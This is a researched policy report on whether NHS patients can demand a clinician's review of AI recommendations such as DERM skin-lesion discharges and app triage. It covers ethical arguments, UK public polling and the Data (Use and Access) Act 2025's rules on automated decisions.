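# Patients' right to have a clinician review AI recommendations: UK health policy, law and evidence

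## What would it mean to have a clinician review an AI recommendation?

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse brain scans and sort photographs of moles, and has begun using it to question patients about their symptoms. These systems are a form of *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice for a decision about care. Older forms include prescribing systems that warn a doctor when two drugs interact, based on a rule that somebody wrote down and anyone can look up. Systems that have learned from many thousands of past images usually provide no such rule to check, so a person who doubts the output has to judge the patient's images or symptoms afresh.

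An *AI recommendation* is an output of such a system that concerns one patient's diagnosis, risk, urgency or treatment and that someone may act on. Examples include the label "normal" on a scan and advice to see a pharmacist. The note-taking tools now spreading through NHS clinics mostly produce transcripts and summaries, which are not recommendations, though a summary that omits a symptom can lead to a bad recommendation.

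A right to clinician review would let a patient who receives an AI recommendation insist that a qualified person look at the case again. UK health policy has mostly dealt with *human oversight*, which covers any arrangement by which people supervise an AI system, whether or not a patient asks for it. The duty of oversight falls on organisations and clinicians. For example, a hospital could audit its software every month without giving individual patients a way to have their cases reopened.

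### Assistive and autonomous AI

What a review would mean depends largely on whether a clinician has already looked at the case. With *assistive* AI, a clinician considers the output before it affects the patient's care. With *autonomous* AI, the output takes effect without a clinician looking at the case first.

Stroke care is the most widespread assistive use of AI. A patient with a suspected stroke has a CT scan of the brain, and doctors must decide quickly whether to dissolve a clot with drugs or remove it mechanically. Software analyses the scan within minutes and picks out the signs of a major stroke. Digital Health's *AI tool helps spot deadly clots in stroke patients faster, study shows* reports that NHS England confirmed in December 2024 that all 107 stroke centres in England were using AI. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, allows three products (e-Stroke,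 RapidAI and Viz) while more evidence is gathered, on condition that a healthcare professional also reviews the scan. It told hospitals to keep their existing procedures for reporting scans. Its committee found no acceptable studies of how accurate the software is when a professional works alongside it, so the review is a precaution whose effect on accuracy NICE could not measure.

Skin cancer services provide the clearest example of AI working autonomously. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that GPs and others referred more than 650,000 people to the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and that 120,000 of them did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the standard 28 days. It endorses DERM as one way to shorten the queue. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone through a magnifying lens, and DERM, an algorithm that does not update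 itself, assigns it to one of several types. According to NICE, if the features fit more than one type, DERM assigns the more severe. When the label is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. When the label is benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with the result and advice on what to watch for.

Dermatologists therefore review the lesions that DERM flags. If DERM wrongly labels a cancer benign, no dermatologist sees it, and catching it then depends mainly on the patient watching for changes.

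The same software can run as an assistive tool, with a professional doing a "second read" of each case. The company charges £30 per referral for DERM and another £17 if its own dermatologist does the second read. NHS England advises hospitals new to DERM to consider starting with second reads and moving to autonomous use once they are confident in how it works locally. For patients with black or brown skin, it advises a second read throughout the three years in which NICE is waiting for further evidence, because the data so far include fewer of them. The hospital, following national advice, decides which patients get a human reader as part of its oversight of the software, and the advice does not provide for a patient to ask for one after the result.

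Autonomous use has grown beyond a small experiment. DERM was in use at 25 trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) by May 2026, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026). In October, Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported that it had gone live across 18 trusts in the South East, discharging people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. Its maker, Skin Analytics, counts over 260,000 NHS patients by December 2025 in *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways*, but does not separate autonomous use from use with a second read. A comparison of the two in ordinary practice is still to come. The University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* study plans to compare the autonomous pathway with other pathways in up to 16 trusts.

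AI is common elsewhere in hospitals, where it mostly assists clinicians. In September 2025, the UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* reported that 50% of hospital trusts were deploying AI to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer.

The planned triage tool in the NHS App, which sorts patients by urgency and by the service they need, is harder to classify as assistive or autonomous. The tool, which Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls My NHS GP, asks questions that adapt to the patient's answers. In the pilot at a Sussex practice, it wrote a summary that a clinician reviewed before the practice contacted the patient, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). Used this way, the tool is assistive AI. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes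 a broader role, in which the tool either passes information to clinicians or directs the patient to a service, which may be a pharmacy or self-care at home. NHS England did not specify whether a clinician reviews that direction before the patient gets it. If none does, the tool is autonomous for the patients it directs away from a doctor.

NHS England expects more than 200,000 patients to have access to the tool by mid-2027, and every user of the App to have it by April 2028. It reported 29% fewer people in the practice's phone queue during the pilot, but Pulse noted that it did not publish how many patients had used the tool. People will still be able to contact their practice in the existing ways.

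### Five things that go by the name of review

People who call for "a human in the loop" or "a second pair of eyes" may have quite different arrangements in mind.

| | Who starts it | When | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sign-off | The service, for every case | Before the recommendation takes effect | Usually the AI's output beside the scan or record | The recommendation: accept, amend or reject |
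| Review on request | The patient | Once the patient knows of the recommendation | The case file, often with the AI's output in it | The recommendation and the next step in care, if the service gives the reviewer that authority |
| Independent second opinion | The patient, a clinician or a standing rule | Usually before treatment or discharge | The images, history or patient, without the AI's answer at first | Nothing directly: it adds a judgement, and someone must settle any disagreement |
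| Refusal from the start | The patient | Before the software processes the case | No AI output exists | Everything: the clinician makes the whole decision |
| Complaint or appeal | The patient or a relative | After the outcome | The record of what software and staff did, and what followed | After a complaint, mainly explanation, apology and future practice; on appeal, the decision itself |

In most policy documents, clinician review means routine sign-off. This covers every patient, including those who would never think to ask for a review, but the clinician starts with the AI's answer already on screen. That can lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing because it gives no warning, when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. For example, a driver might follow a satnav into a flooded lane despite being able to see the water.

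Experiments have tested clinicians for the same lapse. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) lists over-reliance on automated outputs among the poorly understood risks of digital systems. The American legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues, in an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), that the oversight of medical AI already relies too heavily on individual clinicians checking each recommendation. A similar concern arises in UK data protection law, where it matters whether a person's involvement in a decision was meaningful.

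To request a review, a patient needs a reason to doubt the result, perhaps a symptom that has since got worse, and needs to know that there was an AI recommendation. *AI in NHS care*, an analysis by the patient-feedback body Healthwatch of what the public told it in 2025, calls on the NHS to make clear whenever AI supports a patient's care and to what level. Otherwise, a right to request a review would mostly help patients who happened to find out that AI was involved.

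Requesting a review does not determine how the clinician carries it out. If a dermatologist sees the AI's "benign" result before assessing the case, that result can sway their judgement, as it can in routine sign-off, no matter who requested the review. In an independent second opinion, the clinician reaches a view before seeing the AI's answer. A review described as a "second read" may not work this way.

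A review also depends on the information the reviewer has. One patient told Healthwatch that details entered into an AI triage system had repeatedly failed to reach the GP. A reviewer who had only the summary could not have noticed that they were missing. Similarly, a clinician who independently reviews the photographs in a skin cancer case cannot find lesions that were not photographed. Clinical experts told the NICE committee that a face-to-face appointment may reveal such lesions because it allows a whole-body examination.

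If a patient refuses the use of AI from the start, there is no AI recommendation to review. NHS England's advice on DERM implies that patients can refuse, since it says hospitals should obtain informed consent before the software analyses any images. Patients who refuse still need another route to a dermatologist and may wait longer. Practice is less settled for the note-taking tools. Healthwatch found that some GPs and hospitals promised to tell patients each time so that they could opt out, while others said they would not seek consent before each consultation.

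A complaint is the last step, and it often comes after the harm has happened. In England, patients complain first to the provider or the body that pays for the service, and if dissatisfied they can then go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. The process can establish what went wrong and may prevent the same harm to other patients, but it is too slow to get a missed cancer treated in time. An appeal, meaning a procedure that can replace the original decision, would be more useful to a patient who is still ill, if it were quick.

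### Three invented cases

Ruth is 63 and has had a cough for two months. Her GP sends her for a chest X-ray, and software marks the image normal. A radiologist with a long list to finish looks at the image, sees the label and gives it routine sign-off. If Ruth asks for another look, the new reviewer may find both the software's conclusion and a colleague's in the file, and would have to set them aside to judge the image afresh.

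Dennis has a mole on his back that has changed shape. His GP refers him, a nurse photographs the mole, AI software labels it benign, and the hospital discharges him from the urgent pathway. No clinician has looked at the photographs, so if Dennis asked for a review, it would be the first time one did. His letter may not make this obvious. Under the arrangements described in NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, discharged patients receive their results with written advice from a healthcare professional, which Dennis could easily mistake for a dermatologist's opinion of his mole.

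Hanif, who is 34, has stomach pain on a Sunday evening. He answers an app's questions, and it advises him to rest, drink fluids and treat the pain at home. The record contains only his answers to the questions the software selected, with no image to re-examine, so a clinician who just reread it would have little more information than the software had. For a useful review, a clinician would probably need to talk to him that night, because some causes of stomach pain cannot wait until a practice opens on Monday.

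Nobody in these cases knows whether the software was right. Ruth's X-ray may well be normal, and Dennis's mole may well be harmless. A reviewer can also overturn a correct recommendation.

### Who does what in the UK

Six public bodies share the field.

- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, a category that includes AI software with a medical purpose. In September 2025 it set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported a year later.
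- NHS England runs the health service in England, distributing money and issuing guidance to hospitals and GP practices. The government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish the body and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care, but NHS England was still launching national programmes in its own name in July 2026.
- NICE assesses whether treatments and technologies, AI among them, are good enough and good enough value for the NHS to use.
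- The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects hospitals, GP practices and other providers of care in England.
- The General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors for the whole UK, sets the standards they must meet and can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise.
- The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, including its rules on decisions that machines take about people.

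They cover different parts of the UK. Health is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, and NHS England's instructions apply only in England. Data protection and medical device law are reserved to the UK Parliament, although Northern Ireland follows the European Union's rules on devices, as the MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025) explains. A right to review written into data protection law would therefore cover Ruth, Dennis and Hanif wherever in the UK they lived. If it were written into the rules of the NHS in England instead, a patient in Cardiff or Glasgow would depend on what the Welsh or Scottish government had decided.

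## Why might patients want this right, and what speaks against it?

An AI recommendation can be wrong about one patient even if the software is right about most, and that patient bears the consequences. A clinician who looks at the case afresh will sometimes notice the mistake. The checks a hospital arranges for its own purposes do not reach everyone who needs one. No clinician looked at Dennis's photographs, for example. This is the argument for letting patients start a review themselves.

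Each step of this argument can be disputed. The clinician may be a worse judge than the software, the time spent on review may do more good elsewhere, and the patients who ask for review may not be the ones with wrong results. Defenders of such rights also give reasons that have little to do with catching errors, and these reasons support somewhat different rights.

Thomas Ploug, a professor of data and AI ethics at Aalborg University in Denmark, and the bioethicist Søren Holm have argued for several patients' rights concerning AI. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) said patients need at least to know that AI played a part in their care, how it did so, and what data it used. He added rights to contest the outcome, to get a second opinion and to refuse AI in favour of "human only" care. In *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024),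 the health lawyer Hannah van Kolfschooten argues for two more, a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact. She observes in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right…* (2024), an article on the EU's data protection law, that the first is not one of the traditional patients' rights.

None of these is quite a right to have a clinician review an AI recommendation. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that the second opinion could come from another, independent AI system instead of a physician. This is a serious option if the only aim of review is to catch errors, because a different system might catch more than a tired doctor would, and it would leave clinicians free for other patients. The systems would have to be truly independent, since two trained on similar images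 may miss the same cancers. A second system also would not help a patient who wants a person to listen.

### Autonomy and the patient's own values

Ploug and Holm argue for a right to refuse AI partly on the grounds that a good doctor, besides diagnosing, helps patients work out what they want and act on it. Software that ranks treatments by expected survival puts length of life first, but a woman of 84 may prefer one good year at home to two years in and out of hospital. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug points out that patients also differ in how much they care about accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care.

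One objection is that many AI recommendations concern facts. Whether Dennis's mole is malignant does not depend on his values, and asking about them will not help a dermatologist diagnose it. But some doubt remains after the diagnosis, and his values do affect what should be done about it. A man whose sister died of melanoma may prefer a biopsy and a scar to a small chance of a missed cancer. He could discuss that with a reviewer, but not if he only receives a letter calling the mole benign.

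Ploug and Holm also appeal to a right to act on "rational concerns about the future", which they say allows patients to refuse AI in their own care. A concern is rational if the patient can explain how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation is consistent and fits both the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. Ploug and Holm's examples include a monopoly over AI diagnosis and AI systems taking control of key institutions.

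The philosopher Joshua Hatherley objects that this argument would also give patients a right to refuse managed care, the American system in which insurers hold down costs by controlling which doctors and treatments patients can have. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, but in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning…?* (2024), Hatherley says the claim that they have a right to refuse it is false, or at best an aspiration. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?* (2020), a reply to Ploug and Holm, accepts the right to refuse AI but rejects the same argument for it, because somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

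Both objections seem sound, but they are much weaker against a right to review. A patient can ask for a second look because they doubt the result, without needing a theory about the future of society, and the hospital can go on using the software for everyone else.

### Patients unlike those the software learned from

Software can be accurate on average but unreliable for a particular group. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of a tool that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls and gives more weight to chest pain than to shortness of breath. Since chest pain is more typical of men and breathlessness of women, the tool would be more likely to diagnose a male caller correctly, even if its overall score were excellent. NHS England advises having a professional read every DERM case on black or brown skin, which addresses the same problem.

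Hatherley sees a double standard here, because clinicians also have biases about race, gender and class, and nobody expects them to warn patients about these. He adds that experts often distrust algorithms and prefer their own judgement, so they may be more likely to act on their own biases than on the software's. A review might then replace the software's bias with the clinician's.

The argument from fairness holds even if clinicians are as biased as software, provided they go wrong about different patients, so that each has a chance of catching the other's mistakes. That chance shrinks if the clinician sees the AI's answer first. Many biases also show up only in statistics about large numbers of patients. A doctor looking at one case cannot tell that the software does worse for women, though she may still be able to tell that a particular woman is ill.

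Hatherley's stronger objection is that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from hospitals, regulators and developers. If a system has serious weaknesses, he argues, hospitals should give it a very narrow role or keep it out of the clinic until its makers have fixed them. Hospitals can run it on real cases before anyone acts on its output, audit it for bias and monitor it after launch. He is writing about disclosure, but the argument also applies to review, because a hospital should not be able to buy poor software and rely on worried patients to find its errors.

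Ploug and Holm's *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* gives reasons for preferring regulation based on patients' rights to regulation based on risk. Risk-based regulators ask whether a system is safe enough for the population, but even a very safe system gives some patients wrong results. Those patients need a remedy, however well the system was tested. The two approaches are compatible, and a hospital that has tested its software well should receive fewer justified requests for review.

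### If the software is the better judge

Suppose software sorts 1,000 moles into cancerous and benign and gets 50 wrong, while a dermatologist working alone would get 100 wrong. If the dermatologist reviewed every case and their judgement always overrode the software's, the number of errors would double. This is the most serious objection to the claim that review protects patients, and it gets stronger as the software improves.

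It depends, however, on the rule for settling disagreements. The hospital could, for example, do a biopsy whenever the two disagree. If they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 140 moles and both be wrong about only 5, so biopsies of the 140 would leave only those 5 errors. But 95 of the 140 people would have a biopsy even though the software had been right about them. In practice the gain would be smaller, because moles that software gets wrong are often difficult for people too.

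Patients who ask for a review are also not a random sample. If a patient's mole has started to bleed since it was photographed, the software lacked that information, so its answer is more likely to be wrong for her than for the average patient. The same isn't true of a patient who is merely anxious. Experiments on clinicians can measure how often reviewers correct an error and how often they commit a *wrongful override* by rejecting a recommendation that was right.

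### Someone to answer and someone to listen

Patients can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis they doubt, but if software discharges them, they may struggle to find anyone who made the decision. Holm therefore includes who is legally responsible for a decision among the things patients need to know to contest it. A right to review would at least oblige a clinician to look at the case and give an answer.

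Yet a right can also protect those it is meant to hold to account. Hatherley warns that hospitals and developers could defend themselves by arguing that they had done their duty by telling the patient about the software. A hospital could similarly point out that the woman with the missed cancer never asked for a review. Lawmakers could prevent this by providing that patients who do not ask for a review keep all their other claims.

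Van Kolfschooten's right to human contact addresses a different complaint, that nobody listened. Hanif might want to tell someone that his stomach pain began around his navel and has moved to the right, which the app never asked about. A critic could reply that a friendly phone call explaining the app's advice would be enough, without a new decision, and for some patients it would. But Hanif wants to be heard because what he says could change the advice, so the person who calls him needs the authority to change it. If a clinician only reread his file without speaking to him, that would do very little to address this complaint, even if the reading were accurate.

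### Whether patients must first be told

Patients cannot ask for a review of a recommendation they do not know about, so the right seems to require clinicians to disclose their use of AI. Hatherley denies that clinicians have a moral duty to disclose it. Medicine already relies on much technology that patients have no say in. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) explains that the NHS does not have to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians deliver care, just as it does not have to offer one from digital X-rays or electronic records.

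Hatherley's conclusion is only about whether clinicians do something wrong by not telling patients that they use AI. He leaves open whether telling them would be wiser. He also considers only software that supports a clinician's decision. He distinguishes a right to refuse diagnosis by a machine alone from a right to refuse any diagnosis that involves a machine, and his argument about disclosure concerns only the second. It does not cover software that discharges patients without a clinician.

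For assistive AI, the NHS could avoid the dispute by letting patients ask for a second look at any important diagnosis, whoever or whatever produced it. Ruth could then question her X-ray result without knowing that software had read the image. But people decide whether to ask based on what they think has already happened. If Dennis believes that a dermatologist studied his photographs, he has less reason to want another opinion.

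### Who waits and who asks

Each review uses up some of the clinicians' time that the software saves. How much depends on how many patients ask and on the kind of review. If software discharged 100,000 people, one in twenty asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes at a screen, the reviews would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of one dermatologist's working time. That seems manageable for a national service. If those reviews were clinic appointments instead, the 5,000 extra appointments would be harder to defend to the people already waiting, some of whom have cancer. Limiting the right to recommendations with serious consequences, and starting with a remote review, would meet much of this objection.

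The objection about confident patients is more awkward, because it makes fairness, an argument for the right, into an argument against it. To use the right, someone has to notice a problem, believe it is worth raising and persist if the first answer is dismissive. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (an AI scribe is a note-taking tool) describes a patient who, as a healthcare professional, was able to spot a misdiagnosis in their AI-written summary and get it corrected. Another patient, who has a communication disability, found that the AI's notes did not match what they had meant to say, and that GPs were unaware of their communication needs or unwilling to consider them. Healthwatch warns that some patients who are uncomfortable with a tool will not feel able to ask for it to be turned off, and will avoid sensitive subjects instead.

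Clear letters and letting relatives and carers make the request would help, but they would not remove the difference between these two patients. For groups that the software may serve badly, requiring a clinician to read every case from those groups is fairer than a right that each patient must claim, though it would not help a patient who is unusual in a way nobody predicted.

### What people in the UK have asked for

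The UK public wants clinicians to stay involved when AI affects care. People have mostly asked for this as a general safeguard, and rarely for a review that an individual patient could demand.

The Health Foundation, a charity that researches health policy, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to run workshops in March and April 2026 with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff and online. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI*, participants put accuracy first. They generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time in a real-world setting, a demanding standard given how little time many clinicians have. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, particularly in diagnosis, and valued speed only once accuracy and oversight were assured. The foundation's report on the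 workshops and its polling, *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) by Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, also found that support for AI depended on strong safeguards. The workshops show what people think after hearing from experts and discussing the issue, but 78 people are too few to estimate national percentages.

The National Commission's call for evidence received 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026, including 511 from individuals and 238 from organisations. The MHRA (2026) found strong consensus among them that AI should support professionals and should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions. Patients and members of the public expected a human clinician to check clinical decisions involving AI. Professionals worried about relying on AI at the expense of their own judgement, and industry also favoured keeping a human "in the loop".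 Among patients and the public, 83% disagreed that current transparency rules were sufficient, compared with 54% of industry respondents. These people chose to respond, so the figures do not represent the population. More importantly, the questions were about regulation, monitoring and liability, and none covered whether patients should be able to request a review. One was about who should be liable when a professional wrongly overrides a correct AI answer.

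The Commission's wider research came closer to the subject. The regulator's news story *MHRA landmark report reveals public views on AI in healthcare* (2026) summarises the public's expectations as safety checks, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Within that programme, the charity coalition National Voices held three online workshops with 26 people (11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability). Participants wanted plain information, a person to speak to and the chance to opt out where needed. Across the programme, the Commission's researchers also found a clear expectation that people should know how to question or challenge a decision. A right to review would meet that expectation, but so would a better complaints procedure.

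The programme also included discussions with 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations, who wanted AI to support clinical judgement without replacing it. They feared that staff under time pressure would trust it too much, and that junior staff in particular might not feel safe challenging it. They also described the strain of overseeing AI outputs without clear guidance on when to rely on them or who is responsible. A right to review would add to that work unless the NHS provided time for it.

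The most relevant survey question comes from a King's College London poll of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026. If an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis, 55% would want a second doctor to review it before anyone made a decision. Another 26% would leave the final decision to their own doctor, and 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed that it was more accurate than doctors in that type of case. Only 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Most people therefore wanted a second doctor's review to happen automatically when their doctor and the AI disagreed. The question does not cover Dennis, whose case no doctor had seen.

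The same poll asked when people would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional reviewing them. The most common answer, from 36%, was that a professional would always have to review such decisions. This answer was more common among people aged 65 and over (47%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (21%). Others accepted unreviewed decisions for minor conditions (27%) or once AI had proved as accurate as professionals (23%), and respondents could choose more than one circumstance. Trust in doctors also had limits. When asked about predicting who was at risk of a stroke, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI, but the share was 45% when the question described the doctor as at the end of a long and busy shift.

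When people have asked for a protection that individual patients could use, they have mostly asked to be told about AI beforehand and given a choice. In the King's poll, 63% said that patients should be told in advance, and be able to opt out, if AI reads their test results and suggests diagnoses, and 58% said the same of AI that reviews scans or decides a patient's place in the queue. Healthwatch found a stronger preference about note-taking tools in a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 81% wanted professionals to tell them about the tool and ask for consent before using it. A further 11% did not want to give consent each time but still wanted to be able to opt out. Overall, 69% would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the notes, which would cover every patient's notes, including those of people who would never ask for a check.

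## Does the law in England already give patients a right to human review?

Data protection law already gives patients in England a right to human review of some AI recommendations, but not of most. The right applies when software makes an important decision about someone and no human plays a meaningful part in it. Dennis very probably has this right because no clinician looked at his mole, but Ruth very probably does not, because a radiologist signed off her X-ray. Other areas of law give her some of the same help as a review would, but none lets her insist on one.

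### The old Article 22 and its replacement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after Brexit. Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the UK wording, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces in *Article 22*, this right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it, or if the person had explicitly consented.

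Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person could obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where domestic law authorised the decision, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 gave them a month to ask for it to be reconsidered, or for a new decision that was not based solely on automation. Solely automated decisions could be based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

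Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Parts of the section took effect when the Act became law in June 2025, and the rest on 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". That description is fair for a bank or an employer but less accurate for a hospital, because Article 22B keeps a prohibition with exceptions for decisions that use health data, and nearly every AI recommendation in a hospital uses such data.

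### How firm the current guidance is

The Act leaves its main terms open, so its effect depends largely on how the regulator interprets them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same powers, according to a notice from the government's digital and culture department, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

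The final guidance is late. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) gave summer as the expected date, while the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in preparation, gave "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final.

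Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter expect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but they have no such duty towards the draft guidance. The regulator's readings of the Act that follow come from that draft, so they are provisional.

### Is there a decision, and is it significant?

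Article 22C gives a patient safeguards only if a decision is significant and solely automated. The Act does not define "decision". The regulator's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), describes one as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. A system that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, makes no decision of its own. A prescribing alert that appears whenever a doctor enters two listed drugs is therefore probably not a decision. Software that weighs the features of Dennis's mole and labels it benign evaluates him, so its label probably counts as a decision.

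A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a "similarly significant effect". The ICO gives approving or refusing access to a public service as an example of a legal effect. It lists health, including access to medical interventions, among the areas where an effect may be similarly significant. Discharge from the urgent cancer pathway fits the health example well, because it ends a patient's access to a specialist unless someone refers them again.

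Hanif's case is harder because the app only advised him to treat his stomach pain at home, and he remained free to ignore it and phone NHS 111. A hospital lawyer might compare the advice with the ICO's example of a video service that recommends films, which is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. But someone who trusts the app may stay at home with appendicitis, and the ICO stresses that context matters. If the app also controlled whether Hanif could book a GP appointment, there would be a much stronger argument that it had taken a significant decision.

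In a service that handles many people, the same kind of decision may matter greatly to some and hardly at all to others. The ICO's draft guidance says the organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell the two groups apart. A triage app could hardly do this in advance, because its purpose is to find out who is seriously ill.

### Did a human take a meaningful part?

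Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its draft, the ICO expects the human to review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, to have the authority to change the decision, and to take the relevant data into account. The human should also have enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails.

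They have to review the decision about each person before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. People who only design the system or enter its data do not count as reviewers. Dennis's discharge therefore does not become a human decision just because a nurse photographed his mole or a professional sent him standard written advice without looking at the photographs.

Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their health. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. The same is true of an image classifier whose results come without reasons, so a hospital that uses one should have to provide more evidence of human review than a reviewer's name on a form.

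The government can change the test without a new Act, because Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. Ministers could, for example, decide that approving a scan with the AI's label already on screen is not enough, or they could accept a very light check. They do not appear to have used this power so far. The ICO's draft is based on the wording of the Act, and the 2026 regulations that Arnold & Porter describe concern the code of practice.

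### The extra condition for health data

Even if a hospital offers every safeguard, it may let software alone take a significant decision using health data only if it meets one of two conditions in Article 22B. The first is that the patient has given explicit consent. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the patient, or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. The NHS normally processes health data under a separate provision for delivering care, which does not satisfy Article 22B.

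NHS England advises hospitals to obtain informed consent before using DERM, but this may not count as explicit consent under data protection law. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says the request should be separate from other consents, name the type of data, and explain the logic of the automated decision and its likely consequences. Patients must also be free to refuse and to withdraw. If Dennis signed a form agreeing to "computer analysis of photographs", he probably did not agree to be discharged without a dermatologist.

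A hospital could instead argue that the law authorises the decision. Under the ICO's broad reading of this condition, no statute has to mention automated decisions, provided that the organisation has a legal power to do the task and automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to do it. NHS trusts have statutory powers to provide care, and a long queue for dermatologists would support the argument that automation is proportionate. The trust would still have to record its reasoning and meet one of 23 public interest conditions. If it did, it would not need the patient's explicit consent under Article 22B, so the extra protection for health data does not amount to a right to refuse.

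### What the patient can then ask for

When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the information must concern the individual decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. It also says the organisation should explain which factors contributed and must explain how to challenge the decision, preferably when giving the result. Dennis's letter should therefore tell him that software assessed his mole and how to ask for a person to look at it. If hospitals followed this advice, they would largely answer the objection that patients cannot ask for a review of something they do not know about.

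Making representations includes supplying information that the system did not have. Dennis could report that the mole has bled since the photograph was taken, and the ICO expects the reviewer to consider this alongside the original data. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, and the organisation should monitor how often reviewers do so, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the software. A hospital cannot meet this duty by auditing a sample of cases, because the patient must be able to start the review.

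The right has three weaknesses for patients. Article 22C provides for review by a human but does not mention clinicians. The ICO's draft says the reviewer should be suitably qualified, and it would be hard to argue that someone without clinical training is qualified to overrule a diagnosis, but a hospital might have an administrator handle the request first. The draft also does not ask the reviewer to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Dennis has a right to a review if he asks for one, but that review may be far from independent.

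The Act is also less specific than the guidance about what human intervention must involve. Article 22C refers only to "human intervention", whereas section 80 requires police forces that withhold these safeguards, for example to protect a criminal investigation, to reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". The ICO sensibly says that intervention must not be tokenistic, but this is the regulator's interpretation and a court could disagree.

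An organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within a month, but it can take two further months if the request is complex. A hospital could therefore take longer over Dennis's review than the 28 days it had for his whole diagnosis, and even a day would be too long for Hanif. Ministers could set shorter deadlines under Article 22D, which allows regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards.

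An organisation that breaches these rules risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Patients can complain to the Information Commission or go to court.

### What a clinician's sign-off does to the right

The ICO's draft distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens during the decision, from human *intervention*, which the person can ask for afterwards. This leaves a large gap, because if a clinician was meaningfully involved, the decision was not solely automated, so Article 22C does not apply and the patient has no right to intervention.

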